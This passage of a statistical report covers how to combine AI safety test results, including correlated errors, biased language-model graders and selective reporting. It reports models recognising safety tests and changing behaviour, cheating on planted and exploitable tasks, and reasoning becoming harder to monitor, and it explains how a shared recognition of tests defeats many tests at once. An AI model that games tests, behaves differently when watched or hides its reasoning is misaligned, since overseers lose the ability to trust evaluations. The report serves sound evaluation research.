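A single test is also heterogeneous, because some questions are harder than others. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), report AI 800-3 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two things a score can measure. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the benchmark's fixed set of questions. Generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions, which is usually what a claim about risk concerns.

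The difference affects how much an evaluator gains from repeating a test. Suppose a model scores 83% on 100 questions. If it always gets the same 83 right, repeating the test adds no information, and the standard error of its generalized accuracy stays at about 3.8 percentage points. But if it has an 83% chance on every question, ten repeats cut the standard error to about 1.2 points. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the study, describes a milder version of this contrast. Models averaged about 83% on both a set of word problems about tables and a set of logic problems, but they answered each table question more consistently, and the table questions differed more from one another.

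Keller and colleagues estimate these quantities with generalized linear mixed models. Like Ho and colleagues' capability index, this method estimates ability and difficulty together, but it does so for single questions. It treats the questions' difficulties as draws from a distribution, as a random-effects meta-analysis does with true effects. They applied the method to 22 AI models and three benchmarks. It usually gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averaging did, but it requires more assumptions about the data. NIST notes that two AI models can differ significantly on a benchmark's own questions without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

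*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) applies these methods to safety benchmarks, including BBQ and *SafetyBench*. It gives each prompt its own baseline so that repeated answers to one prompt do not count as independent evidence. Generalized accuracy still covers only questions like those in the benchmarks, which may not represent real use.

### Whether a few tests can measure the spread

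Critics of these models can object that a handful of tests is too few to estimate τ² precisely. In the eight-test example, the 95% confidence interval for τ runs from 0.24 to 1.37. A new setting's odds ratio would probably lie between 0.9 and 2.8 if τ were at the lower end, but between 0.09 and 28 if it were at the upper end, a range so wide that it is almost uninformative.

The objection is strongest when a set of tests appears to agree. If the true τ were 0.3, eight tests with standard errors of 0.40 would produce a significant Q only about 25% of the time, and the estimate of τ² would be zero about 28% of the time. An evaluator who switched to common-effect pooling because Q was not significant would often ignore real differences. Extra runs of each test help only up to a point, because τ describes variation between tests. Even with 40 tests of the same precision and the same observed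 spread, the interval for τ would run from 0.41 to 0.81.

Bayesian statisticians reply that evaluators usually know something about τ before they begin. A developer could base its prior on how much the log odds ratios varied between tests in its comparisons of earlier pairs of models. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that evaluators could store what they learn about a model and use it as the prior for later tests.

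The choice of prior can also determine the answer. The table shows results for the eight-test example under three half-normal priors for τ. A half-normal distribution allows only positive values and makes larger ones less likely, at a rate set by its scale.

| Scale of the prior for τ | 95% of the prior lies below | Median estimate of τ after the data | Chance that a new setting more than doubles the odds |
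|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 32% |
| 1.0 | 1.96 | 0.61 | 34% |

The two wider priors give nearly the same answer, but the narrow one overrides the evidence of disagreement. The narrow prior is still a plausible choice. Luettgau and colleagues use a scale of 0.1 for the variation between domains and call their priors mildly informative, although coding and reasoning differed by about 1.8 in log odds. Their thousands of answers outweighed the prior, but with only twenty answers per domain, the same prior would pull the two scores much closer together.

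Evaluators therefore need to publish the result under several priors, as they would for any other disputed choice. Here, a developer willing to accept at most a 5% chance of doubling the odds in a new setting would hold back the model under all three priors. A developer willing to accept a 20% chance would release it under the narrow prior but not under the other two. Before relying on the narrow prior, that developer should run more tests in different settings or find a good reason for choosing it.

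A small τ would not prove that the tests were right either. If a biased grader shifted all eight results by the same amount, Q, I² and τ² would not change.

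## Tests that make the same mistakes

A grader that shifts all eight results by the same amount creates an extreme case of dependence, the tendency of results to err together. Averaging reduces independent errors because some results are too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel. Errors from a common source do not cancel, so dependent tests provide less information than the same number of independent tests. Dependent tests also tend to agree, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

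### The effective number of tests

Suppose *k* results each have a standard error of *s*, and the errors in any two of them have a correlation of *r*. A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means they are identical. The variance of the average is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by *k*². There are *k* variances of *s*² and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances of *r* × *s*², so

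variance of the average = *s*² × (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

An average of *m* independent results would have a variance of *s*²/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number of tests, which is how many independent tests would carry the same information:

effective number = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Eight tests with an error correlation of *r* = 0.5 are equivalent to 8/4.5 ≈ 1.8 independent tests. Adding tests raises this number toward 1/*r*, so it never exceeds 2 at this correlation.

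If the eight tests in the invented example share one true effect, a correlation of 0.5 between their errors raises the standard error of their average from 0.14 to 0.40/√1.78 = 0.30. The average log odds ratio stays at 0.45, but its 95% interval widens from (0.17, 0.73) to (−0.14, 1.04), which includes zero. The table shows results for other correlations.

| Error correlation | Eight tests are worth | Forty tests are worth | Most that any number is worth | Standard error of the eight-test average |
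|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 40 | No limit | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 8.2 | 10 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 4 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.95 | 2 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.38 |

Evaluators rarely know *r*, but they can calculate how large it would have to be to change their conclusion. Here the average stops being significant once *r* exceeds about 0.23. A reader who knows that the same team built all eight tests with the same software may think a correlation that large is quite likely.

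Shared errors also hide disagreement between tests. If the tests' errors have a correlation of 0.5, chance produces only half as much variation between results, so Q would average 3.5 instead of 7 for eight tests. A low Q is then weaker evidence that the true effects are alike.

Correlated errors can also help an evaluator compare two models. If a new model and its predecessor answer the same questions, an unusually hard set raises both failure rates, and much of that error cancels in the comparison. Correlation is harmful when the errors that remain are correlated across comparisons.

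### Shared questions, software and graders

Tests that reuse questions share chance error. Suppose two 100-question tests have 50 questions in common, and a model answers each question the same way every time. If both scores are used to estimate the model's performance on similar questions, their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The overlap may not be obvious, because test makers can reword old questions or turn them into longer conversations. Overlap also spreads contamination, since a leaked question raises the score on every test that includes it.

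Shared software can cause larger errors. A harness that cuts off long answers could make a model look incapable on every task that needs one. Extra runs with the same settings would not correct such an error. All 499 runs of AISI's hacking simulation, for example, had internet access, apparently left on by accident.

Many tests also share a grader, because developers use language models to score answers that would take people too long to read. AISI's *LLM judges on trial* describes systematic biases in such graders. They tend to give higher marks to models from their own family, and can favor longer answers or a particular style. A grader's bias toward its own family largely cancels out when an evaluator compares a new model with its predecessor from that family, but not when the models come from different developers. A bias toward long answers still distorts the comparison with a predecessor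 if the new model writes longer answers.

AISI proposes using one statistical model to evaluate the AI model and the grader at the same time. It predicts each score from a weighted sum of factors, such as which AI model answered, how long the answer was, and whether a person or a language model graded it. The weight on each factor estimates its effect with the other factors held constant. To estimate a grader's effect, an evaluator needs some answers that a person or a different grader has also scored. If one grader scored everything, the evaluator can't distinguish that grader's bias from a real difference between the AI models.

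Standard errors calculated from the number of runs usually leave out this uncertainty. Suppose the evaluator in the eight-test example thinks the grader may have shifted every log odds ratio by the same unknown amount, typically about 0.2. The variance of the average is then the variance from chance plus the variance from the grader:

standard error = √(0.40²/8 + 0.2²) = 0.24

Doubling the number of tests would reduce the standard error only to 0.22, and no number of tests would bring it below 0.2. If people regraded a sample of answers and halved the uncertainty about the grader to 0.1, the standard error with the original eight tests would fall to 0.17. Regrading would therefore be a better use of the evaluator's time than writing eight more tests.

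### One ability behind many scores

Tests with different questions, software and graders can still measure the same thing. Researchers look for this with factor analysis, which tries to explain the correlations between many scores with a few hidden quantities. In the simplest version, each score has two parts:

score = loading × general ability + a part specific to the test

If scores and ability each have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between two tests across many AI models is the product of their loadings. Two tests with loadings of 0.8 have a correlation of 0.64, even if they have nothing in common except general ability. Researchers estimate the loadings from the observed correlations.

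*Safetywashing* (Ren and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to safety by measuring, across dozens of chat models and benchmarks, how strongly common safety benchmarks correlate with general capabilities and with the computing power used in training. Many of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capabilities. A developer could therefore improve its safety scores by training a more capable model and then present the improvement as progress in safety, which is what the title means. A low correlation does not necessarily mean a benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues caution, since a test scored at random would correlate with nothing.

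More recent results are mixed. In 2025, Ho and colleagues' capability index predicted scores fairly well, but mostly on tests of reasoning, mathematics and similar skills. In Desai and colleagues' 2026 comparison, BBQ resembled reasoning tests, which fits the 2024 finding. But many safety benchmarks with the same label ranked models differently, which one general ability cannot explain. General capability therefore seems to influence some safety scores but not others, so evaluators have to check each test for its influence.

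Whether this counts as an error depends on the claim, which in the eight-test example is about how often the new model will behave harmfully in use. If a more capable model fails less often because it understands requests better, and the same happens in use, the improvement is real, but treating it as evidence of safer inclinations would be an error. Suppose better comprehension alone lowered each of the eight log odds ratios by 0.3. At equal comprehension, the average would have been 0.75 instead of 0.45, so each test would have understated the change in the model's inclinations by 0.3.

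The formula for the effective number of tests uses the correlation between errors in one comparison, so correlations between test scores across models should not go directly into it. Two accurate tests of the same behaviour should have highly correlated scores, because models differ in that behaviour. The scores alone do not show how much of the correlation comes from shared errors.

### Estimating dependence from groups of results

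When evaluators know which results share a source of error, they can group those results and assume independence only between groups. Robust variance estimation does this, and evaluators don't need to know *r* to use it. Within each group, the evaluator adds up the results' differences from the average, then squares the total. Errors in the same direction accumulate before the squaring, so they raise the standard error.

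Suppose four graders each scored two of the eight tests, in the pairs A and B, C and D, E and F, and G and H. The distances from the average of 0.45 add up to −1.70, −0.40, 0.30 and 1.80, and the squares of these totals sum to 6.38. With equal weights, the evaluator divides by the square of the number of tests and multiplies by 4/3 to correct for having only four groups:

standard error = √(6.38/8² × 4/3) = 0.36

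With each test as its own group and a correction of 8/7, the answer would be 0.25, the same as the random-effects standard error.

The method is unreliable with so few groups. If the graders had instead scored the pairs A and H, B and G, C and F, and D and E, the distances within each pair would nearly cancel. The standard error would then be 0.02, which is implausibly small for eight small tests. Researchers usually need dozens of groups, or further corrections if they have fewer.

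A three-level model makes more assumptions but also shows where the variation arises. Rohde, Klingwort and Borgs (2025), in *A meta-analysis on the performance of machine-learning based language models*, used one to combine studies of software that classifies the sentiment of Twitter posts, for example as positive or negative. They had 195 accuracy figures, but these came from only 20 studies, each of which contributed between 2 and 39. After transforming the figures to make their variance more stable, they modelled result *i* in study *j* as

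*yᵢⱼ* = μ + ξⱼ + ζᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

This model splits the random-effects model's single term for real differences into two. The first, ξⱼ (xi), is the difference between study *j* and the overall average, and the second, ζᵢⱼ (zeta), is the difference between result *i* and the others from the same study. All the results from one study share its ξⱼ, which makes them dependent.

The average accuracy was 80%, with a 95% interval of 75% to 85%. Differences between studies accounted for about 71% of the variation and differences within studies for about 29%, while chance error was negligible. Two true accuracies from the same study therefore have a correlation of about 0.71. The formula for the effective number shows that a study with two results is equivalent to about 1.2 independent results, and a study with 39 to only about 1.4. All 195 results together are equivalent to between 23 and 28 independent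 ones. If Rohde and colleagues had treated all 195 as independent, the interval would have run from about 78% to 82%, less than half its proper width.

Evaluators could group AI safety tests by grader, software or developer and use the same model, but both methods can detect a shared error only by comparing groups that do not share it. If one grader scored all eight tests, the tests form a single group, and their distances from the average always add up to zero. The robust method would then give a standard error of zero, or no answer if the evaluator applied the correction for the number of groups. To estimate an error common to every test, evaluators need evidence beyond the test results, for example from having people regrade some of the answers.

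### The ten-pass example

An error shared by several tests can go unnoticed in an average, but it does more harm when a judgment relies on a model passing every test. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. A safe model always passes each test, and a dangerous one has a 60% chance of passing each test. The model passes ten tests.

If the tests are independent, a dangerous model would pass all ten with probability 0.6¹⁰ = 0.6%. The prior odds of danger are 1 to 9, so the odds after ten passes are 0.006/9, a probability of 0.07%.

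Now suppose a dangerous model has a 10% chance of passing every test for one shared reason. It might recognise all the tests, or they might all leave out the circumstances in which it misbehaves. Otherwise it still passes each test independently with probability 0.6. The chance that a dangerous model passes *n* tests is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6ⁿ

and the odds of danger after *n* passes are this chance divided by 9. For ten tests the chance is 10.5%, which leaves a 1.16% probability of danger, about 17 times as high as before. As *n* grows, the second term disappears and the first does not. The odds approach 0.1/9 = 1/90, a probability of 1/91, or 1.10%. No number of passes can take the probability below this floor.

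| Tests passed | Probability of danger if the tests are independent | With a 10% chance of passing everything for a shared reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3% | 6.6% |
| 3 | 2.3% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 1.9% |
| 10 | 0.07% | 1.16% |
| 20 | 0.0004% | 1.10% |
| No limit | 0% | 1.10% |

When safe models always pass, the odds that a model is dangerous cannot fall below the prior odds multiplied by the chance that a dangerous model passes every test for a shared reason. Ten more tests of the same kind would lower the probability only from 1.16% to 1.10%. Halving the chance of such a shared failure to 5% would lower it to 0.62% with the original ten tests. If the model instead passed an eleventh test of a different kind, which catches 40% of the dangerous models that the first ten miss for the shared reason, the probability would fall from 1.16% to 0.70%. Safety engineers value independent lines of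 argument for the same reason.

This floor is hard to see from the correlation between tests. Among dangerous models, the correlation between passing one test and passing another is only about 0.06, so the formula for the precision of an average would treat the ten tests as 6.4 independent ones. But as evidence of safety, ten passes are worth only about 4.4 independent passes, and no number of passes would be worth more than about 4.5. The formula overstates the evidence because a judgment based on ten passes depends on how often all ten tests miss the same dangerous model. Two tests both miss a model only slightly more often than they would by chance, but all ten miss it together much more often than chance.

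A perfect record can even raise the probability that a model is dangerous. Suppose a safe model passes each test with probability 0.98, failing only by accident, while a dangerous model that passes for the shared reason never fails. A safe model would pass 200 tests in a row only 1.8% of the time, compared with 10% for a dangerous one. After 200 straight passes, the probability of danger would be 39%, almost four times the prior. This assumes the safe model's failures are independent, but an evaluator who expected a few accidental failures should still ask why there were none.

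The 10% is the weakest part of the calculation. Researchers cannot estimate it from passes, because a dangerous model that always passes has the same record as a safe one. They can train models to be dangerous in known ways and count how many pass every test, but these models may hide their behaviour better or worse than one that became dangerous by accident. If the shared chance could be anywhere from 1% to 30%, the floor could be anywhere from 0.1% to 3.2%.

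### How often models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness could make tests by different teams fail in the same way, because they may all look artificial to the model. In one test that AISI ran before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. The model may not have concluded that it was being evaluated in all of those runs, and the figure comes from one test. But if the figure is typical, very few runs show how the model behaves when it doesn't consider the possibility.

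OpenAI acknowledges the same problem. It says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), a summary of press coverage. In *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026), OpenAI says fixed tests are one of several methods it uses. It also monitors models during training and deployment, and audits them adversarially by actively searching for misbehaviour.

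Chinese models show this behaviour too. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported in June that their awareness of being tested had risen within a few months from almost nothing to near the American level. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for instance, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that a test which one generation of models treated as real will work on the next.

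These measurements cover only the test awareness that models express in writing. Apollo Research found it in 43% of samples from a version of GPT-5.5 and 16% from GPT-5.6 Sol, as the news site Forkast reports. Sol may have recognised fewer tests than GPT-5.5, or it may have recognised as many and written about them less often. Apollo's later figures for GPT-6 Astra were 41% and 51%.

AISI's recent work suggests the distinction will matter more. Evaluators commonly use one AI agent to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) says that several properties that make this possible are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected. If models can do more reasoning without writing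 it down, evaluators may see less awareness even when the models have more of it. Tests that rely on the same reasoning monitor would then become less reliable together.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Recognising a test distorts the result only if the model behaves differently because of it, so even a 96% awareness rate might leave the results undistorted. Researchers can check for such a difference by changing whether the model believes it is being tested and keeping everything else the same. They can tell the model that it is in an evaluation, remove the cues that give the test away, or alter the internal activity associated with recognising tests. They can also compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in similar situations in real use.

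In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) used two of these methods at OpenAI to study long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide how to respond. All six models behaved correctly less often in evaluations than in comparable real situations. The tests therefore made the models look less safe than they were, which is the opposite of what most people worry about.

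Telling the agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. But when Hsu and Arnesen told it what the evaluation was testing, its success rate shifted substantially, in opposite directions for correct and incorrect descriptions. The gap between tests and real use was also largest for the models that most often guessed the objective wrong. For example, an agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might continue despite a warning that would stop it in real use.

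These results support the view that awareness alone need not change behaviour, but they also point to a problem with combining tests. If several tests look like the same kind of exercise, a model may misread all of them in the same way, making the tests' errors correlated. These errors could go in either direction, because a model may do better in the tests than in use if it guesses correctly, and worse if it guesses wrongly.

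Telling a model that it is in a test also gives it little new information if it already suspects this in nearly every run, so finding no effect does not show that awareness is harmless. An experiment that lowers suspicion would be more informative, because it would create the low-suspicion condition that ordinary tests lack.

Some models do respond to an announcement. In a small experiment in November, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave Claude models a task with a planted opportunity to cheat. Adding a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but cut its predecessor Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and its author calls it very tentative. The line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the result is compatible with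 Hsu and Arnesen's finding that the stated objective matters more than being in a test.

On a set of tests with planted opportunities to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on average and almost never in most environments, while Opus 5.5, the next best model, cheated in about 30%. But Fable 5.2 also cheated when peralice gave it an ordinary programming task that had no planted opportunity but had exploitable flaws in its scoring. One such task cannot establish how the model behaves in general, but it suggests that much of the improvement could be specific to tests with planted opportunities. If so, adding more of these tests would repeat the same error.

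*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) says that awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations that rely on behaviour. Together with the results from OpenAI, this suggests that the effect depends on the model, the test and what the model believes about the test. A developer therefore needs to measure the effect for its own model. An estimate from the previous generation may be badly out of date, since the one line that barely affected Fable 5.1 had a large effect on its successor.

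Evaluators can also try to remove the signs that let a model recognise a test. OpenAI uses a method it calls deployment simulation, in which a new model continues real past conversations, as Astra did in the coding simulation. OpenAI says that this realistic context seems to significantly reduce models' awareness of being tested. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* found that awareness in these simulations was much closer to the level in real traffic than awareness in traditional tests was. In a study of GPT-5.4, the method also predicted behaviour after release. The LessWrong post *Predicting LLM safety before release* reports that, among kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted a rise or a fall in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for a baseline of deliberately challenging prompts.

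Such a simulation could serve as the eleventh test in the ten-pass example, because a dangerous model that recognises artificial tests may not recognise a replayed conversation. But it can show only behaviour common enough to appear in the replayed conversations, so it may miss a rare but catastrophic action. Agents are also harder to simulate than chat, because their behaviour depends on files, networks and the results of earlier actions. OpenAI uses another model to imitate tool responses, but an agent that notices an inconsistent response may still realise that its actions have no real effects.

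## Results that are missing or were selected

The methods so far take the list of results as given, but selective reporting can make that list misleading even when every result on it is accurate.

Suppose the developer in the invented eight-test example actually ran twelve tests and left out four, whose log odds ratios averaged 1.2. The average of all twelve is

(8 × 0.45 + 4 × 1.2) / 12 = 0.70

so the new model's odds of failure are 2.0 times its predecessor's, not 1.57 times. The eight published results give no hint of this, because their standard errors allow for chance and not for missing tests.

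Now suppose that outside researchers produced the same eight results. Researchers tend to publish striking failures and often leave dull passes unpublished. If they left out four dull results averaging −0.3, the average of all twelve is 0.20, an odds ratio of 1.22. The same eight results could therefore come from a model that doubles the odds of failure or from one that barely raises them, depending on who chose what to publish. Ulurmak and Kurban describe opposite selection pressures on attack papers and developer reports in the AI safety literature. An evaluator cannot rely on the two biases to cancel, since they may differ in size and affect different tests.

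### Antidepressant trials

Publication bias is hard to measure because nobody can see the missing results. Antidepressants are an exception. Companies that want a drug approved in the United States must report all their later-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so its files contain the trials that journals never published.

In 2008 Erick Turner and others compared the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the journal articles. According to the review *Reporting bias in medical research*, the FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals had published 37 of them. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were unpublished. In the journals, 94% of the trials appeared positive, compared with 51% in the FDA's files. The average benefit over placebo, as a standardised difference, was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files.

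Some of this bias came from trials that journals did publish. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* followed 105 trials, including those 74, and found ten negative trials that articles had presented as positive by omitting unfavourable outcomes or switching the main outcome. Pooling can also be selective. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) describes two negative trials of one drug that were published only as a single pooled analysis with a positive result. That analysis had changed the method for handling patients who dropped out. With the original method, the pooled effect was 0.10 and its 95% interval included zero.

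The size of this bias is a poor guide to the size of any bias in AI testing, where the incentives differ and there is no comparable file of complete results. But AI developers can bias results in the same ways, by leaving out a test, choosing a different measure of failure after seeing the results, or merging two bad results into a better one.

### Choosing the best of several runs

A developer may publish every test and still select within it. Suppose someone runs test A five times with equivalent settings, running both models afresh each time, and reports the result most favourable to the new model. The lowest of five independent results lies on average 1.16 standard errors below the truth, so the shift is

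1.16 × 0.40 ≈ 0.47

If the developer did this for all eight tests, a true average difference of 0.45 between the models would appear as about −0.02, or almost none. The shift would be 0.23 with two runs per test and 0.62 with ten. If the developer reran only the new model and kept the predecessor's results, the shift for five runs would be smaller, about 0.33, because about half of the chance variance comes from the predecessor.

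Trying several configurations is good practice in a capability test, but the highest score is the one most likely to be inflated by luck, so evaluators should repeat the winning configuration on fresh questions. When Anthropic corrected scores in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, it re-verified only the best-scoring of its single-agent configurations. That is the right one to check first, but if its score falls, another configuration may now be the best.

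The most disputed case of this kind concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that the site let some developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they chose. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4. To see how much this practice could raise a score, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a competitor with its own models on the site.

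LMArena, which operates the site, disagreed in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlap, so their difference is ordinary chance error. This is true, but it does not answer the criticism, because chance error becomes bias when a developer can discard the lower score.

LMArena's stronger argument is that the gain from selection is small. It calculated that picking the best of 50 versions after 3,000 votes raises a score by about 11 points, and that the gain fades as new people vote on the released model. Singh and colleagues' simulations gave much larger figures, about 50 points for 20 versions in one passage and about 100 points for ten in another. LMArena objected that these figures depend on how widely the researchers assumed the scores to vary. If the versions differ in quality, part of the gain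 comes from choosing a better model, which benefits anyone who uses it.

Users may not get the version of a model that a company evaluated. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models. Seven published safety metrics, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that the model it served was the one it had evaluated. Most safety tests also don't collect new data that could correct a lucky score. A developer usually runs a fixed test before release and publishes the result, so a lucky score stays in the record. On Chatbot Arena, by contrast, new votes keep arriving, and LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

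### Choosing the grader

Evaluators can also select a result through their choice of grader, perhaps without realising it. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) reanalysed a trial of a reading programme in 30 American schools. When trained people scored the pupils' essays, the programme's estimated effect was 0.44. Eight language models then scored the same essays with the same rubric, and the estimated benefit ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 depending on the model. In a second reanalysis, of Russian state television, the choice of model could reverse the direction of the result.

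Checking how well a grader agrees with people would not have settled which estimate to trust. The model whose scores correlated best with the human ones, at 0.73, gave a rather small effect, and the one that came closest to the original estimate had a correlation of 0.65. Yang and Wang's simulation shows how this can happen. They set the true log odds ratio between two groups at 1.0 and gave each of three graders a different pattern of errors:

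| Grader | Accuracy | Estimated log odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Makes mistakes at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Mostly misses cases in the treated group | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Mostly misses cases in the comparison group | 93.8% | 1.43 |

An evaluator comparing two AI models could justify using either of the more accurate graders, but would reach very different conclusions depending on which one they used. Anyone who tries several graders should therefore report the results from all of them, or choose one before seeing any results.

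### Training towards the tests

Anthropic uses its safety evaluations to decide whether a model is ready to deploy and what the next round of safety training should focus on. Both uses are sensible, but combining them makes the tests weaker evidence of safety, because once a developer has adjusted a model until it passes a test, the pass partly shows that the adjustment worked on that test.

Choosing between checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) introduces a bias even if none of them was trained on the tests. Suppose a developer has ten equally safe checkpoints and releases the one with the best average on the eight invented tests. The predecessor's results stay the same, so only the chance error in each checkpoint's results matters, and the standard error for the average of eight tests is about 0.10. The best of ten lies about 1.54 standard errors below the truth, so a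 true average of 0.45 would appear as 0.30. Choosing the best run of every test would cause a larger shift, because here the chance errors in different tests partly cancel before the developer chooses.

Training can have a much larger effect. Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mix from zero to 70%. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard doesn't represent the live site because it has only 500 questions and uses a language model as judge. But most safety tests are also fixed sets of questions, and many are also judged by a language model, so the experiment may be more relevant to them than to Chatbot Arena.

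A developer can protect a test's validity by keeping some questions out of training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 originally stated that the company had trained only on the public training questions of ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning test. Anthropic corrected the card to say that it had also trained on the public test questions. The mistake did not invalidate the published score, which came from a separate, semi-private set of questions that Anthropic had not used in training.

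Results also go missing when developers drop saturated tests. Ulurmak and Kurban cite an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 had high or very high saturation. Dropping a test that neither model fails any more barely changes a precision-weighted average, but a later model could then get worse at what the test measured without anyone noticing. Developers could guard against this by occasionally rerunning old tests, which usually takes few resources.

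### What developers leave out of their reports

Developers have many tests to choose from. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which only 12 had been used to evaluate leading models by March 2024. Important decisions may also rest on tests that are not public. Industry staff interviewed for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) stressed that safety evaluations inform consequential decisions, but the evaluations they described did not include published benchmarks.

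Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, compared 186 reports that developers had issued with their models and 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders. They scored each source from 0 (nothing) to 3 for how much detail it gave about seven topics, such as bias, privacy and environmental impact. Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. Part of this gap arises because the researchers searched for outside studies of these topics but included developers' reports even if they never mentioned them.

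The trend over time is better evidence of selection. Meta reported bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but mentioned them only vaguely for its latest, and Google and Anthropic showed similar declines. Reporting of environmental impact fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, although earlier reports had shown that it was feasible. One employee of a commercial developer told Reuel and colleagues that companies "don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". Another said that evaluations often happen only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or are legally required. The researchers interviewed only ten people, and their study did not cover dangerous capabilities. A missing result may also mean that the developer never ran the test, not that it hid the result.

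*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked developers' reports against STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. All the reports were weak on examples of the test material and on elicitation conditions. Without these details, a low score is hard to interpret. Documentation for AI agents is even thinner. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes an index of 30 agents, only four of which had their own system cards.

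Longer reports have gaps too. The Claude Mythos 5.2 system card reports that in 43% of audit transcripts, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. cheema's critique of the card argues that confusing wording and incomplete disclosure still leave the prevalence of evaluation awareness unclear. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, notes that outsiders cannot reproduce some headline results because they depend on internal methods or very large computing budgets. It also found that Anthropic disclosed more about contamination and comparisons between models than OpenAI or Google did. Simply counting the problems each company admitted would therefore penalise Anthropic for disclosing more.

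### Correcting for missing results

Statisticians have several methods for estimating what is missing from a set of published results. Most check whether small studies report different results from large ones, a pattern that selective publication tends to create. Large studies usually get published whatever their results, because they cost so much, but small ones may get published only if their results are interesting.

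A **funnel plot** can reveal missing results. It shows each study's estimate on the horizontal axis and its standard error on the vertical axis, with the most precise studies at the top. Imprecise estimates scatter more widely, so without selection the points form a symmetrical funnel. If small studies with unwelcome results are missing, one side of the funnel's base is empty.

A funnel plot can miss selective publication. Of the 74 antidepressant trials, 23 were unpublished, yet *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that visual inspection of the funnel plots suggested no asymmetry for any of the 12 drugs.

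**Trim-and-fill** estimates how many studies are missing from one side of a funnel plot, removes that many of the most extreme studies from the other side, and recalculates the centre. It repeats these steps until the estimate stops changing, then restores the removed studies, adds a mirror image of each, and pools everything. The method assumes that the complete set would be symmetrical and that the missing studies are the most extreme ones on their side.

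A common version estimates the number missing by ranking the distances of all *n* studies from the centre, from smallest to largest. If *T* is the sum of the ranks on the fuller side, then

number missing = (4*T* − *n*(*n* + 1)) / (2*n* − 1)

In the eight-test example, tests A to D lie below the average of 0.45. Their ranks are 7, 5.5, 4 and 1.5, where tied tests share a rank. The ranks add up to 18, so the estimated number of missing tests is (72 − 72)/15 = 0. Trim-and-fill would therefore leave the average at 0.45, even if the developer had withheld four tests averaging 1.2.

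**Regression on the standard error** fits a line through the results:

*yᵢ* = *a* + *b* × *sᵢ* + error

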